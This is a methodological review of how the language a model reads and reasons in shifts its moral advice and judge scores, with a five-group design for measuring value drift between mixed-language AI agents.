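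Software can also miss answers. Mukherjee and colleagues' program could not find a list of steps in 76% of GPT-OSS-120B's attempts, often because the model described its steps in ordinary sentences. The program treated two empty lists as identical, so the model appeared to behave more consistently across languages than any other model. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the model's measured accuracy 26-fold, although its accuracy on answers the program could read hardly changed.

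### Language or country

A model asked a question in Hindi may infer that the user is Indian and adapt its advice to what it associates with India. The difference would then come from the assumed country, and the same model might give similar advice in English to someone who mentioned living in India.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) varied language and country separately. The audit put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. One dilemma was about an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit averaged their ratings.

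| Condition | What an Indian user's prompt would contain | Average score across countries |
|---|---|---|
| English alone | The dilemma in English | 4.23 |
| Native language alone | The dilemma in Hindi | 3.94 |
| Native language with country label | The dilemma in Hindi, with "I am from India" | 3.74 |
| English with country label | The dilemma in English, with "I am from India" | 3.71 |

To isolate the effect of language, researchers subtract the fourth score from the third, because the country is the same in both and only the language differs. Subtracting the first score from the second is less reliable because switching to Hindi may also change the country the model assumes. The audit also recorded the first condition only once, as the result for the United States, and compared every other country with that result.

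Language changed the score by an average of only 0.03 points across the three models. Adding the country label to a prompt in the user's native language lowered the score by 0.20 points.

Nigeria is a useful check because its "native language" prompts were in English. The two conditions that named the country were therefore identical, and they scored 3.77 and 3.78. The score was 4.17 when the prompt didn't name the country, so naming it made the advice about 0.4 points more collectivist with no change of language.

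The label probably matters more because it gives the model information it could only guess from the language. Jeripity Venkata similarly concludes that the models respond mainly to the identity a user states. The label's effect also varied by country, lowering scores by 0.53 points in Spanish for Mexico and 0.45 in Mandarin for China but raising them by 0.17 in Portuguese for Brazil. A model may therefore be relying on assumptions about each country, which may be outdated or stereotyped.

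The average effect of language is small, but the effect differed between models. With the country label in place, using the native language made Claude's advice 0.144 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.139 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.094 points more individualist, but this change was not statistically significant.

Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude treats a user's native language as a reason to defer to local culture, while Gemini associates it with advice that favours personal choice. The audit did not test this explanation, and it is uncertain whether the two models shift in opposite directions. After a standard correction for testing three models, Claude's result would be borderline and Gemini's would no longer be significant. The audit also used only ten dilemmas, translated once by Google Translate.

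The audit's main finding is that the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. This comparison is weaker than the one between conditions. For example, it compares advice about arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce. Some national averages are also exactly 1 or 5, which is possible only if everyone surveyed gave the same extreme answer. These problems do not affect the comparison between conditions, which does not use the survey data.

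Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about language and country. They collected 332,640 answers to 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Some prompts changed only the language, while others asked the model to answer as a person from a particular country, either in English or in the local language. Naming the country brought the answers closer to those of people there than changing the language did. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the country in English.

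Their country cue is a persona, whereas Jeripity Venkata's is a statement about the user, and the two may have different effects. Wedgwood and colleagues tested both kinds of cue and found that how a prompt introduces a country strongly affects how closely the answers match those of people there. A persona also cannot replace the language itself. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the two in interpersonal advice in 12 languages.

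In the siblings example, a researcher could tell both assistants where the family lives, each in its own language. If the assistants still differed, that would be better evidence that the language they read has an effect, although both might still reason in English.

### Judges that score languages unequally

Many studies use an automated judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Like the labelling model in Anthropic's study, a judge may treat languages differently.

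*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the same answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The scores differed by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. Languages with less text available for training generally scored higher. The judges tended to be more generous when less certain, but uncertainty did not fully explain the pattern.

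Researchers often test a judge by showing it two answers in the same language and checking whether it picks the better one. This test can miss the problem, because a judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer will still rank the Hindi answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues found judges that picked the better answer more than 90% of the time but scored languages very differently.

The half-point difference is more than three times the effect of language on Claude or Gemini in Jeripity Venkata's audit. But Zhou and colleagues' judges scored quality, and a judge that gives higher quality scores won't necessarily rate advice as more individualist. The audit's judges may still have had their own bias. A uniform bias could have changed the size of the effects, but it would have shifted Claude's and Gemini's scores in the same direction, so it cannot by itself explain why the scores diverged.

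*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* used 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Native speakers had labelled the values they conveyed as appropriate or inappropriate. GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging these values differed by 26 points between Spanish (83%) and Chinese (57%). With detailed scoring instructions, its accuracy rose to 79% in Chinese, which became its best language, and fell to 68% in Spanish.

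The detailed instructions made GPT-5.2 a much stricter judge without changing its command of the two languages. It caught nearly all the inappropriate answers but also rejected most of the appropriate ones. A strict judge will look more accurate in a language whose test items are mostly inappropriate. The items also differed between languages, so the results do not separate a judge's skill in a language from the difficulty of the questions.

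Giving the judge its instructions in the language of the answers does not reliably solve the problem. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four judges in 27 languages and found that this raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. Averaging across judges hid the difference, so studies that use several judges should report each one's scores. When three judges assessed how evenly Amayuelas and colleagues' models had argued both sides of an issue, the share of pairs rated fair ranged from 86% to 97%, depending on the judge. But the judges agreed on which topics had the most unfair pairs and which side the models favoured, so those results are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

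The most direct check is to translate one set of answers and have the judge score every version. If the same advice scores 3.2 in English and 3.6 in Arabic, a gap of 0.4 between the siblings' assistants could come entirely from the judge. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that 10–14% of a judge's decisions changed when the language did. It also recommends showing the judge pairs of answers that mean the same thing, which should tie, and swapping the order of the answers in case the judge favours the first. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) swapped the order for most of its judges when comparing English answers with answers in other languages.

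### A short checklist

Before attributing a difference in values to language, researchers should:

- repeat each question in every language, using several wordings, and subtract the disagreement found within one language
- use two independent translations and ask native speakers to compare them
- shuffle the answer options in every language
- report missing answers by language and compare only questions with answers in both
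- state the same country in each language, and also run the test without naming one
- have each judge score translated copies of the same answers, and report the judges separately

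## The language a model reads and the language it reasons in

An agent can read a message in one language (the input language) and write out its reasoning in another (the reasoning language) before it answers. The brother's assistant might read his messages in Arabic, reason about the dispute in English and give its advice in Arabic. If the sister's assistant also reasons in English, the two assistants may differ less to begin with than their messages suggest, and so have fewer differences to lose.

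Many models reason in one dominant language by default, even when the input is in another. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes three stages. The model works out what the input means, often by translating it, then reasons in its dominant language, usually English or Chinese, and answers in the language of the input. Training can change this. *MET* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B reasoned in the user's language less than 1% of the time before training on moral dilemmas in several languages, and about 90% of the time afterwards.

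The reasoning language can also change how a model reasons. *Language Matters* (2025) gave a small model mathematics problems in English and made it reason in different languages. By one count, the model averaged 7.3 checking steps in English, 8.5 in Chinese and only 0.3 in Spanish. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) found that models' visible reasoning differed between languages in all 21 language pairs tested, even when the final answer was the same. Different steps could more easily lead to different advice about a family dispute than to different answers to a mathematics problem, because the dispute has no single correct answer.

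### Changing one language at a time

Most comparisons of languages change the language of the whole prompt, so the reasoning language may change along with the input language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two separately, using English and Chinese. In one of its dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend financially unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been dating for six months.

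| Language of the dilemma | Reasoning language | The model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | The parents are in the wrong |
| English | Chinese | The parents are not in the wrong |
| Chinese | English | The parents are in the wrong |
| Chinese | Chinese | The parents are not in the wrong |

An ordinary test would include only the first and last rows, so it would show that the verdict changed, but not whether the model had read the Chinese story differently or reasoned about it differently. The middle rows show that in this case the verdict followed the reasoning language. The model gave more weight to equality when it reasoned in English and to loyalty when it reasoned in Chinese.

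The researchers used two sets of dilemmas. The first contained 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, mostly towards family. The second contained 1,048 scenarios from a Chinese collection, mostly about workplaces and public life. The researchers rewrote these scenarios in the style of the Reddit posts. Language models translated each set into the language of the other.

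Nine models judged the dilemmas in all four combinations. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to, so the researchers could test them only in the ordinary way.

For each combination, Li and colleagues calculated the condemnation rate, which is the share of dilemmas in which the model decided that the narrator was in the wrong. They then measured two effects:

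effect of input language = average over both reasoning languages of |rate with Chinese input − rate with English input|

effect of reasoning language = average over both input languages of |rate with Chinese reasoning − rate with English reasoning|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change counts, not its direction. Suppose that a model had these condemnation rates, which are invented:

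| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 50% | 40% |
| Chinese dilemma | 46% | 38% |

Changing the reasoning language lowers the rate by 10 points in the first row and 8 in the second, an average of 9. Changing the input language lowers it by 4 points in the first column and 2 in the second, an average of 3.

In the experiment, reasoning language had about twice the effect of input language. It shifted the condemnation rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points on the first set of dilemmas and 6.9 on the second, compared with 3.5 and 3.3 for input language. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make the models more lenient, although nearly all of them were already more lenient than the human verdicts that came with the dilemmas.

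### Why the average needs care

A few models account for most of the gap. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the first set with Google Translate, to check that their translation models had not caused the result, they published the effects for eight models:

| Model | Effect of input language (points) | Effect of reasoning language (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.8 | 10.4 |
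| Nemotron | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| GLM | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Grok | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The language a model reads has an average effect of 3.3 points, and the language it reasons in has an average effect of 7.8 points. These averages are similar to those in the original experiment, but the whole difference between them comes from the top three models. Among the other five, both effects average 3.3 points. For two assistants running on Claude or Grok, the experiment gives little reason to expect the reasoning language to matter more than the language they read.

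The condemnation rate also does not show many of the changes in individual verdicts. Across the nine models in the original experiment, changing the input language reversed an average of 18% of verdicts on the first set, as did changing the reasoning language. On the second set, changing the input language reversed 16%, and changing the reasoning language reversed 13%. Reversals caused by the input language went in both directions and largely cancelled out, while those caused by the reasoning language tended towards leniency. The paternity dilemma clearly illustrates one pattern, but in many other dilemmas the verdict changed with the input language.

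Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with language. Each model judged each dilemma once in each combination, with random word choice turned off, so the experiment did not measure how often verdicts reverse when the languages stay the same. Rewording the English posts might have reversed some of the same verdicts.

The researchers also controlled the reasoning language with an instruction that could change the verdict by itself. To get Chinese reasoning, they gave the model a persona, telling it that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Three models, DeepSeek, Grok and Ernie, often failed to switch to English reasoning when the dilemma was in Chinese, and Ernie never did on the second set. If the language of the reasoning were the only cause, these three should have shown a smaller effect than the six models that followed the instruction, but their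 effect was larger (10.7 points compared with 5.2). Among those six, which give a safer estimate, reasoning language had about one and a half times the effect of input language.

In a small test of the persona explanation, Li and colleagues told three models to answer 30 dilemmas in Chinese but to apply the same moral standards as in English. The instruction reduced the share of verdicts that changed by 12% to 33%, depending on the model. Most of the effect remained, although 30 dilemmas are too few for a firm conclusion. The length of the reasoning may also contribute, since shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as English, though this is partly because written Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing.

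The models' priorities changed much less than their severity. The researchers ranked considerations such as care, loyalty and authority by how strongly they predicted each model's verdicts. The rankings were similar in every combination of languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, so a model that became more lenient in Chinese was usually still responding to much the same considerations. A similar change in a conversation between agents would count as value drift, but it would not mean that the agent had reordered its priorities.

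Since the experiment covered only English and Chinese, it can't show whether the effect is specific to Chinese or would occur with any language other than English. It also can't show that the visible reasoning is a complete record of how a model reached its verdict. In the quarter of cases where a model's English and Chinese reasoning were most alike, 14% of the verdicts still differed, compared with 19% overall.

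### Reasoning in many languages

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) controlled the reasoning language without using a persona. They kept the question and the final answer in English but started the model's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking" in one of 15 languages. The model then usually continued in that language. This method changes only the reasoning language, so it avoids some of the problems with Li and colleagues' instruction.

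The researchers asked four models 100 open-ended questions, 15 times each, and counted how many of the 15 answers were meaningfully different. When the models reasoned in English, 26% to 38% of the answers were meaningfully different, depending on the model. When they reasoned in other languages, the average rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Hebrew produced some of the largest increases and Chinese some of the smallest.

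They also tested models on questions from the World Values Survey and scored the variety of the answers from 0, when all 15 were the same, to 100:

| Model | English question, English reasoning | Question in 15 languages | English question, reasoning in 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 52.3 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

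In all four models, varying the reasoning language produced more variety than translating the question did. This agrees with Li and colleagues' averages, but translating a question can also change the language a model reasons in, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

A model that reasons less reliably in Hebrew could give more varied answers in that language without favouring any particular position, so more variety does not necessarily mean different values. Researchers studying drift should therefore measure the same-language baseline separately for each reasoning language.

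### English inside the model

Even a model that reads, reasons and answers in Arabic may rely on English in its internal calculations. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called hidden states. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) studied these with the logit lens, which shows the word a model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. For sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, the words that carried most of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English, then in the language of the sentence in later layers.

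The researchers also steered the models by adding a fixed pattern to the hidden states to push the output in a chosen direction. Patterns calculated from English text worked better than patterns from the language the model was using. They concluded that models make key decisions in a form heavily shaped by English.

Later work makes this conclusion less certain. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several tools to the same hidden states and got different answers. The logit lens detected much more English than a tool that ignores words and matches each hidden state to the language whose typical hidden states it most resembles. No one can observe a model's internal language directly, so the researchers could not say which tool was right.

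The signs of English also varied by model. In translation tests that did not involve English, they were prominent inside Llama-2, an older model trained mostly on English, less prominent in the more multilingual Aya-23, and least prominent in Apertus. Training models to follow instructions barely increased these signs, even though much of that training is in English. All the models in the study were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

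Other evidence suggests that models represent many concepts in a form that several languages share. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that researchers changed the language of a model's output independently of the concept it expressed. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites similar evidence of language-neutral concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But these shared representations are not completely neutral. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that learning a second language changed how models represented English concepts, and that this change was larger than the differences among models trained only on English.

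Whether a model represents ideas the same way across languages or in an English-like form does not determine its values. A model could represent the idea of family duty the same way in Arabic and English and still give it more weight when the surrounding text is in Arabic. It could also represent the idea in an English-like form without adopting the priorities it expresses in English.

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models share representations across languages but express different values depending on the language. The researchers wrote dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, and translated them into five other languages. Each dilemma offered one choice that upheld the value and one that sacrificed it for personal or short-term gain. The researchers calculated the average difference between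 a model's hidden states for the two choices in Chinese. Steering the model with this difference increased its support for the values in all five other languages, which suggests that the languages partly share whatever this difference represents.

Mistral-7B's answers differed between languages even before any steering, although its representations were partly shared. Its average support score was 63.6 in Chinese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. The rejected choices were generally selfish or short-sighted, so steering might have strengthened a general preference for unselfish behaviour rather than a distinctively Chinese value. A general preference would transfer between languages more easily.

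Shared representations could help one agent's argument in English influence another agent working in Arabic, but they do not indicate which agent will change its position.

### The foreign-language effect in people

People's moral judgements can also depend on language. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reported that people judged moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language than in their native one. Studies usually find that people using a foreign language are more willing to harm one person to save several. An early explanation was that a foreign language provokes less emotion.

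Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested this with two dilemmas in which a person can save five people by an act that kills one. The act is pushing someone off a bridge in the footbridge dilemma and diverting a runaway trolley in the trolley dilemma. Using a foreign language made people more willing to act in the footbridge dilemma but not in the trolley dilemma. It reduced emotion in both, so weaker emotion did not explain the difference. The researchers proposed instead that a foreign language makes social and moral norms come to mind less readily.

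The effect now looks small. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found a very small effect, and only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim.

The comparison with language models is loose. In people, the effect depends on whether a language is foreign to them, so English could produce it in an Arabic speaker and Arabic in an English speaker. A model has no native language, although it may have a dominant one. The effect in people, a greater willingness to sacrifice one person, also differs from the leniency that Li and colleagues observed. A person who reads a dilemma in a foreign language may still think about it in their native one, so the human studies do not separate the language of the input from the language of reasoning either.

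### Two predictions for mixed conversations

Li and colleagues tested models one at a time, but their results suggest what might happen when agents talk to each other. If reasoning in Arabic consistently affects an agent's advice, it should affect every reply, even after the agent has read several messages in English. Agents that reason in their own languages should therefore keep more of their differences than agents that all reason in English.

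Testing this requires measuring how much of the initial distance between the agents remains, not just the final distance, because agents that all reason in English may also start closer together. Suppose a pair reasoning in Arabic and English begins 4 points apart and ends 3 apart, so it keeps 75% of its initial distance. A pair reasoning only in English begins 2 points apart. If it ends 1 point apart, it has kept only 50%, as the prediction implies. If it ends 1.5 points apart, it has also kept 75%, and its final distance is smaller only because it started closer together.

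The second prediction is that translating the messages alone should affect an agent's advice less than changing its reasoning language. If a translation system put the English-language assistant's messages into Arabic before the other assistant read them, it would change the input language but not necessarily the reasoning language. Translation alone should shift an agent's advice about half as much as a change of reasoning language would, based on the averages for all nine of Li and colleagues' models, or about two thirds as much, based on the averages for the six that followed the instruction.

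The second prediction applies to averages over many disputes. In a single dispute like the siblings', translation could matter just as much, since input language reversed as many individual verdicts as reasoning language did. The prediction is also weaker for models such as Claude and Grok, for which the two effects were similar. A peer's message also differs from a dilemma because it contains arguments that an agent may accept in any language.

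Testing either prediction requires experimental arms that set the reading language and the reasoning language separately, and a check that agents reasoned in the language assigned. Even if some did not, researchers should compare agents by assigned reasoning language, not by the language they used. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the language a model uses is a result of the experiment, so researchers cannot treat it as randomly assigned. An agent might switch to English mainly in disputes it finds difficult. Reasoning in English would then seem to change its advice, even though the real cause was the difficulty of the disputes.

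## Designing a mixed-language conversation and measuring which way values move

To find out whether one assistant drew the other towards its values, a researcher needs to test each assistant's values privately before and after they talk. The researcher also needs to estimate where those values would have ended up if the two had not met, by running other groups that differ from the first group in only one respect.

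### Testing before and after the conversation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Test each agent privately, in both languages, before it reads anything from another agent.
2. Let the agents discuss the dispute for a set number of turns.
3. Test each agent privately again in the language it has been using.
4. Test it privately in the other language.

Agents should be tested privately because an agent can write "I agree" to keep a discussion moving and still give its old advice when asked alone. The tests must also be kept out of the agents' memories. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) did both in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They gave each agent in a pair a starting opinion and had the two exchange arguments for five rounds. After every round, they privately asked each agent how strongly it agreed with a statement, from −2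 to +2, and kept the question and answer out of its memory.

They also asked about the negation of every statement, such as "climate change is not an important issue to address", because some models tended to agree with whatever they read. A test for the siblings' assistants should likewise ask whether the father should move in with his son and whether he should not. Testing after every round also helps, because the agents in this experiment usually moved most in the first round or two, which a single test at the end would not reveal.

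Testing the agent in the other language helps explain a change. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how much weight the advice gives the father's own wishes, and the model starts at 40 in Arabic and 70 in English. After the conversation, the brother's assistant scores 58 in Arabic. If it still scores 70 in English, its Arabic advice has moved closer to the advice the model already gave in English. If its English score has risen to 88, the conversation has added 18 points in both languages, perhaps through a new argument, so the change is not simply a move toward the model's original English advice. Each test should run on a separate copy of the agent's memory so that answering in Arabic cannot influence the answer in English.

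### What each agent reads and writes

Agents can read one another's messages in the original language, read machine translations, or communicate in English regardless of their users' languages. Reading the original exposes an agent to a foreign language and its partner's arguments at the same time. Translation removes the foreign language but can change the arguments. In the strategy game described earlier, it turned "disarmament" into its opposite.

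English is a common relay language because many agent frameworks use it for internal messages. In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026) measured how much this worsens answers. They gave the small multilingual model Aya-23-8B 300 questions about short passages in each of four languages, and ran every question in three setups. In the first, a single agent read the passage and answered. In the second, one agent extracted the relevant facts and another answered from those facts alone, both in the user's language. In the third, the system translated the same facts into English, the second agent answered in English, and a third agent translated the answer back.

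| Language | One agent | Two agents, user's language | Agents communicating in English | Loss from using English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 13.0 points |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 43.0% | 26.3% | 16.7 points |
| Chinese | 62.7% | 51.0% | 23.3% | 27.7 points |
| Hindi | 57.0% | 44.3% | 13.7% | 30.6 points |

The percentages are the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one. Passing facts between agents lowered scores by 8 to 13 points even in the user's language, and going through English lowered them further. In one case the system translated the name of the American football player Kony Ealy as "Be Like Eli", and the next agent answered "Eli Manning", a different player. In another, "Revolutionary Civil Disobedience" became "Revolution", a loss that would matter a great deal in a discussion of values.

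Exact matching exaggerates some of the damage, since it counted "Sierra Highway" as wrong when the expected answer was "Sierra Freeway". The study also used one small model and measured question answering, not values. But it shows how a relay could bias a values experiment. If the relay uses English, an English-only group needs no translation, while every message in an Arabic-only group is translated twice. If the Arabic-language agents then moved further toward the other agents' values in a mixed group, the cause might be that translation had damaged their arguments.

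The experimenter also needs to check the language of the replies. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, translated 182 English conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, changed the language of the user's last message, and recorded how often the model replied in that message's language.

| Model | Switch from English to another language | Switch from another language to English |
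|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

These models understood the new language, since their accuracy on the tasks hardly changed, but they differed in which language they answered in. If they treated another agent's messages as they treated a user's, two assistants running on GPT-5 would soon both write in the first speaker's language. Two running on Claude Opus 4.5 would probably both end up in Arabic, since the one working in English would switch to Arabic and the one working in Arabic would stay there. In both cases, a conversation designed to be mixed-language would be in a single language after a few turns.

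Instructing a model may not stop it from replying in the wrong language. Kim and colleagues told three of the models always to reply in the language of the user's latest message, and the share of English replies after a switch to English changed by little more than a percentage point. They did not test an instruction that names one language for the whole conversation, which might work better. Researchers should therefore check every message with language-detection software and report how many were in the wrong language. They should do the same for the retest, because a model like Claude Opus 4.5 may well answer an English question in Arabic after a long conversation in Arabic.

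The experimenter also has to choose a language for the instructions. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), agents negotiated in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi but received their instructions in English, so that the games matched an existing test. In a study of values, English instructions would give every agent some English to read, including the agents in an Arabic-only group. Translating the instructions keeps English out of that group but adds one more translation to check. The language each agent reasons in also needs to be assigned and checked, for the reasons given in the previous section.

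### Backbone models, group size, speaking order and memory

If the Arabic-language agent and the English-language agent run on different models, a difference in influence could come from either the models or the languages. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20-round discussion among five agents, each running on a different model, and estimates how much weight each agent gave to the others. The weights were very uneven, with DeepSeek V3 appearing to take 76% of its next opinion from Qwen2.5 and 24% from Mistral Large. In a second version, where agents could also see their own first opinions, DeepSeek V3's weight on Qwen2.5 fell to zero. These estimates come from a single arrangement of starting opinions, so they are weak evidence about which model is generally more persuasive, but they are a reason to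 start a study of language with the same model for both agents.

The cleanest first experiment runs every agent on the same underlying model. Researchers who want to mix models can then run each combination twice, swapping the languages the second time. If the English-speaking agent holds its position only when it runs on one of the two models, language does not explain the difference.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) describes experiments that changed one factor at a time from a standard set-up, and a mixed-language study can do the same. The factors included the number of agents, whether they shared an underlying model, whether they could see one another's confidence, and the order in which they spoke. If an English-language agent always opens the discussion, any extra influence it has could come from its language or from speaking first. Alternating the opening speaker separates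 the two effects. The agents should also have access to equal amounts of the earlier conversation. The same message takes up more of a model's context window in some languages than in others, so a set-up that drops old text when the window is full could remove one agent's first position sooner than another's.

The experiment also needs enough runs to detect rare changes. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents debating questions in English switched to a different answer option in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. Mixing model families changed what the agents said but not the options they chose. A study with ten conversations and multiple-choice tests might detect no drift. A numerical score could register changes too small to alter the chosen option. Researchers should count conversations, not agents, in the analysis because agents who have talked to each other are not independent.

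### The minimum set of groups

Two languages need at least five groups, all with the same backbone model, the same disputes and the same number of turns.

| Group | What happens | Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peer | Each agent reconsiders the dispute alone | Its own first test | Change from repetition and further thought |
| Arabic only | Agents working in Arabic talk to one another | No peer, in Arabic | The effect of discussion in Arabic |
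| English only | Agents working in English talk to one another | No peer, in English | The effect of discussion in English |
| Mixed | Agents read messages in Arabic and English as written | Both single-language groups | The effect of partners who use the other language, including their different views |
| Translated peer | As in the mixed group, but each agent reads everything in its own language | Mixed group | The effect of reading the other language, plus any translation errors |

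The group with no peer is needed because models change their answers even when nobody has tried to persuade them. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) showed each of eight small models its own earlier answer and another agent's opinion, then asked again how likely a statement was to be true. In 41.4% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B's new answer fell outside the range between the two opinions. The figure dropped to 3.7% when Dhayalkar counted only the cases that the model's drift without a peer could not explain.

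The single-language groups are also essential, since agents that share a language can drift too, but these groups are imperfect controls. In the Arabic-only group, every agent starts near 40, so none argues for 70. The Arabic-language agent in a mixed group encounters both a foreign language and strong disagreement, and the disagreement alone could explain its extra movement.

The translated-peer group addresses this problem because it keeps the disagreement but has every agent read only its own language. If Arabic-language agents move 12 points further in both the mixed group and the translated-peer group than in the Arabic-only group, reading English has added nothing. If they move 12 points further in the mixed group but only 4 with translated partners, the 8-point difference may come from reading English or from translation weakening the arguments. To measure the weakening, a researcher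 can add an Arabic-only group whose messages are translated into English and back before the agents read them.

### Distance, movement and direction

Once the tests have produced a score for each agent on each question, the simplest distance between the two sides is

distance = average over all questions of |Arabic-language score − English-language score|

A fall in this distance shows convergence but not who moved. To see that, the researcher works out each side's movement and subtracts what happened in its single-language group:

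net movement = change in the mixed group − change in the single-language group

Two percentages then describe the direction:

share of the gap closed by one side = its net movement towards the other side ÷ the initial gap

share of the convergence = its net movement towards the other side ÷ the total net movement of both sides towards each other

Here is an invented result for the siblings' dispute, using the scale on which higher scores give more weight to the father's wishes:

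| | Arabic-language agents | English-language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed group, before → after | 40 → 58 | 70 → 66 |
| Change in the mixed group | +18 | −4 |
| Change in the single-language group | +6 | −1 |
| Net movement | +12 | −3 |
| Share of the 30-point gap closed | 40% | 10% |
| Share of the net convergence | 80% | 20% |

The gap shrank by 22 points, from 30 to 8. Seven of those would have disappeared without any contact between the languages, because the Arabic-only group rose by 6 and the English-only group fell by 1. The other 15 points are net convergence, and movement on the Arabic side accounts for 12 of them, or 80%.

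Different control results could change this conclusion even if the mixed group's scores stayed the same. If the Arabic-only agents had risen by 15 points instead of 6, the Arabic side's net movement would be 3 points, the same as the English side's, and each side would account for half of the net convergence.

Percentages are unreliable when the gap being divided by is small, because random variation can then look like a large effect. For this reason, Dhayalkar, who calculated a similar ratio (an agent's movement divided by its distance from its peer), used only pairs at least 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. When a model's two profiles are close, it is better to report the net movements in points, with a margin of error. In the example, a margin of 4 points would leave it uncertain whether the English side had moved at all.

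Averages can also hide a gap altogether. Suppose that the model scores 70 and 30 on two questions in English, and 40 and 60 in Arabic. Both profiles average 50. If the Arabic-language agent moves to 55 and 45, its average is still 50, but it has gone halfway to the English profile on each question. A measure that works for any number of questions is

progress towards the other profile = sum of (movement × gap) ÷ sum of (gap × gap)

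where the gap is the other side's starting score minus the agent's own. The Arabic-language agent's movements are +15 and −15 and its gaps are +30 and −30, so its progress is (450 + 450) ÷ (900 + 900), or 50%. Since the effect of language often reverses from one topic to another, as Amayuelas and colleagues found, researchers will need this version more often than the simple one. They can subtract the control group's movement on each question first.

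Agents' free writing offers another way to check which direction values move. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models debate who was to blame in everyday dilemmas, and another model labelled up to five values in each explanation. A value counted as inherited if a model first used it after changing its verdict and its opponent had used it in the opening round. For example, "personal autonomy" would count as inherited if the brother's assistant first cited it after changing its verdict and its partner had cited it in the opening round. Agents working in Arabic may inherit more values from English-language partners than they pass on. This measure also needs a control group, because an agent might have reached the same value on its own.

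### Movement to a third position

Both sides can also move to a position that neither held. Suppose that the Arabic-language agents go from 40 to 80 and the English-language agents from 70 to 85, while the control groups stay where they were. The gap falls from 30 points to 5, so the agents have converged, but the English side has moved 15 points away from where the Arabic side began. The formula for the share of the convergence would give the Arabic side 40 ÷ (40 − 15), or 160%, which is meaningless because the share only makes sense when each side moves towards the other. Researchers should therefore always report both signed movements and the change in the midpoint. Here the midpoint rises from 55 to 82.5, compared with a rise from 55 to 62 in the earlier example.

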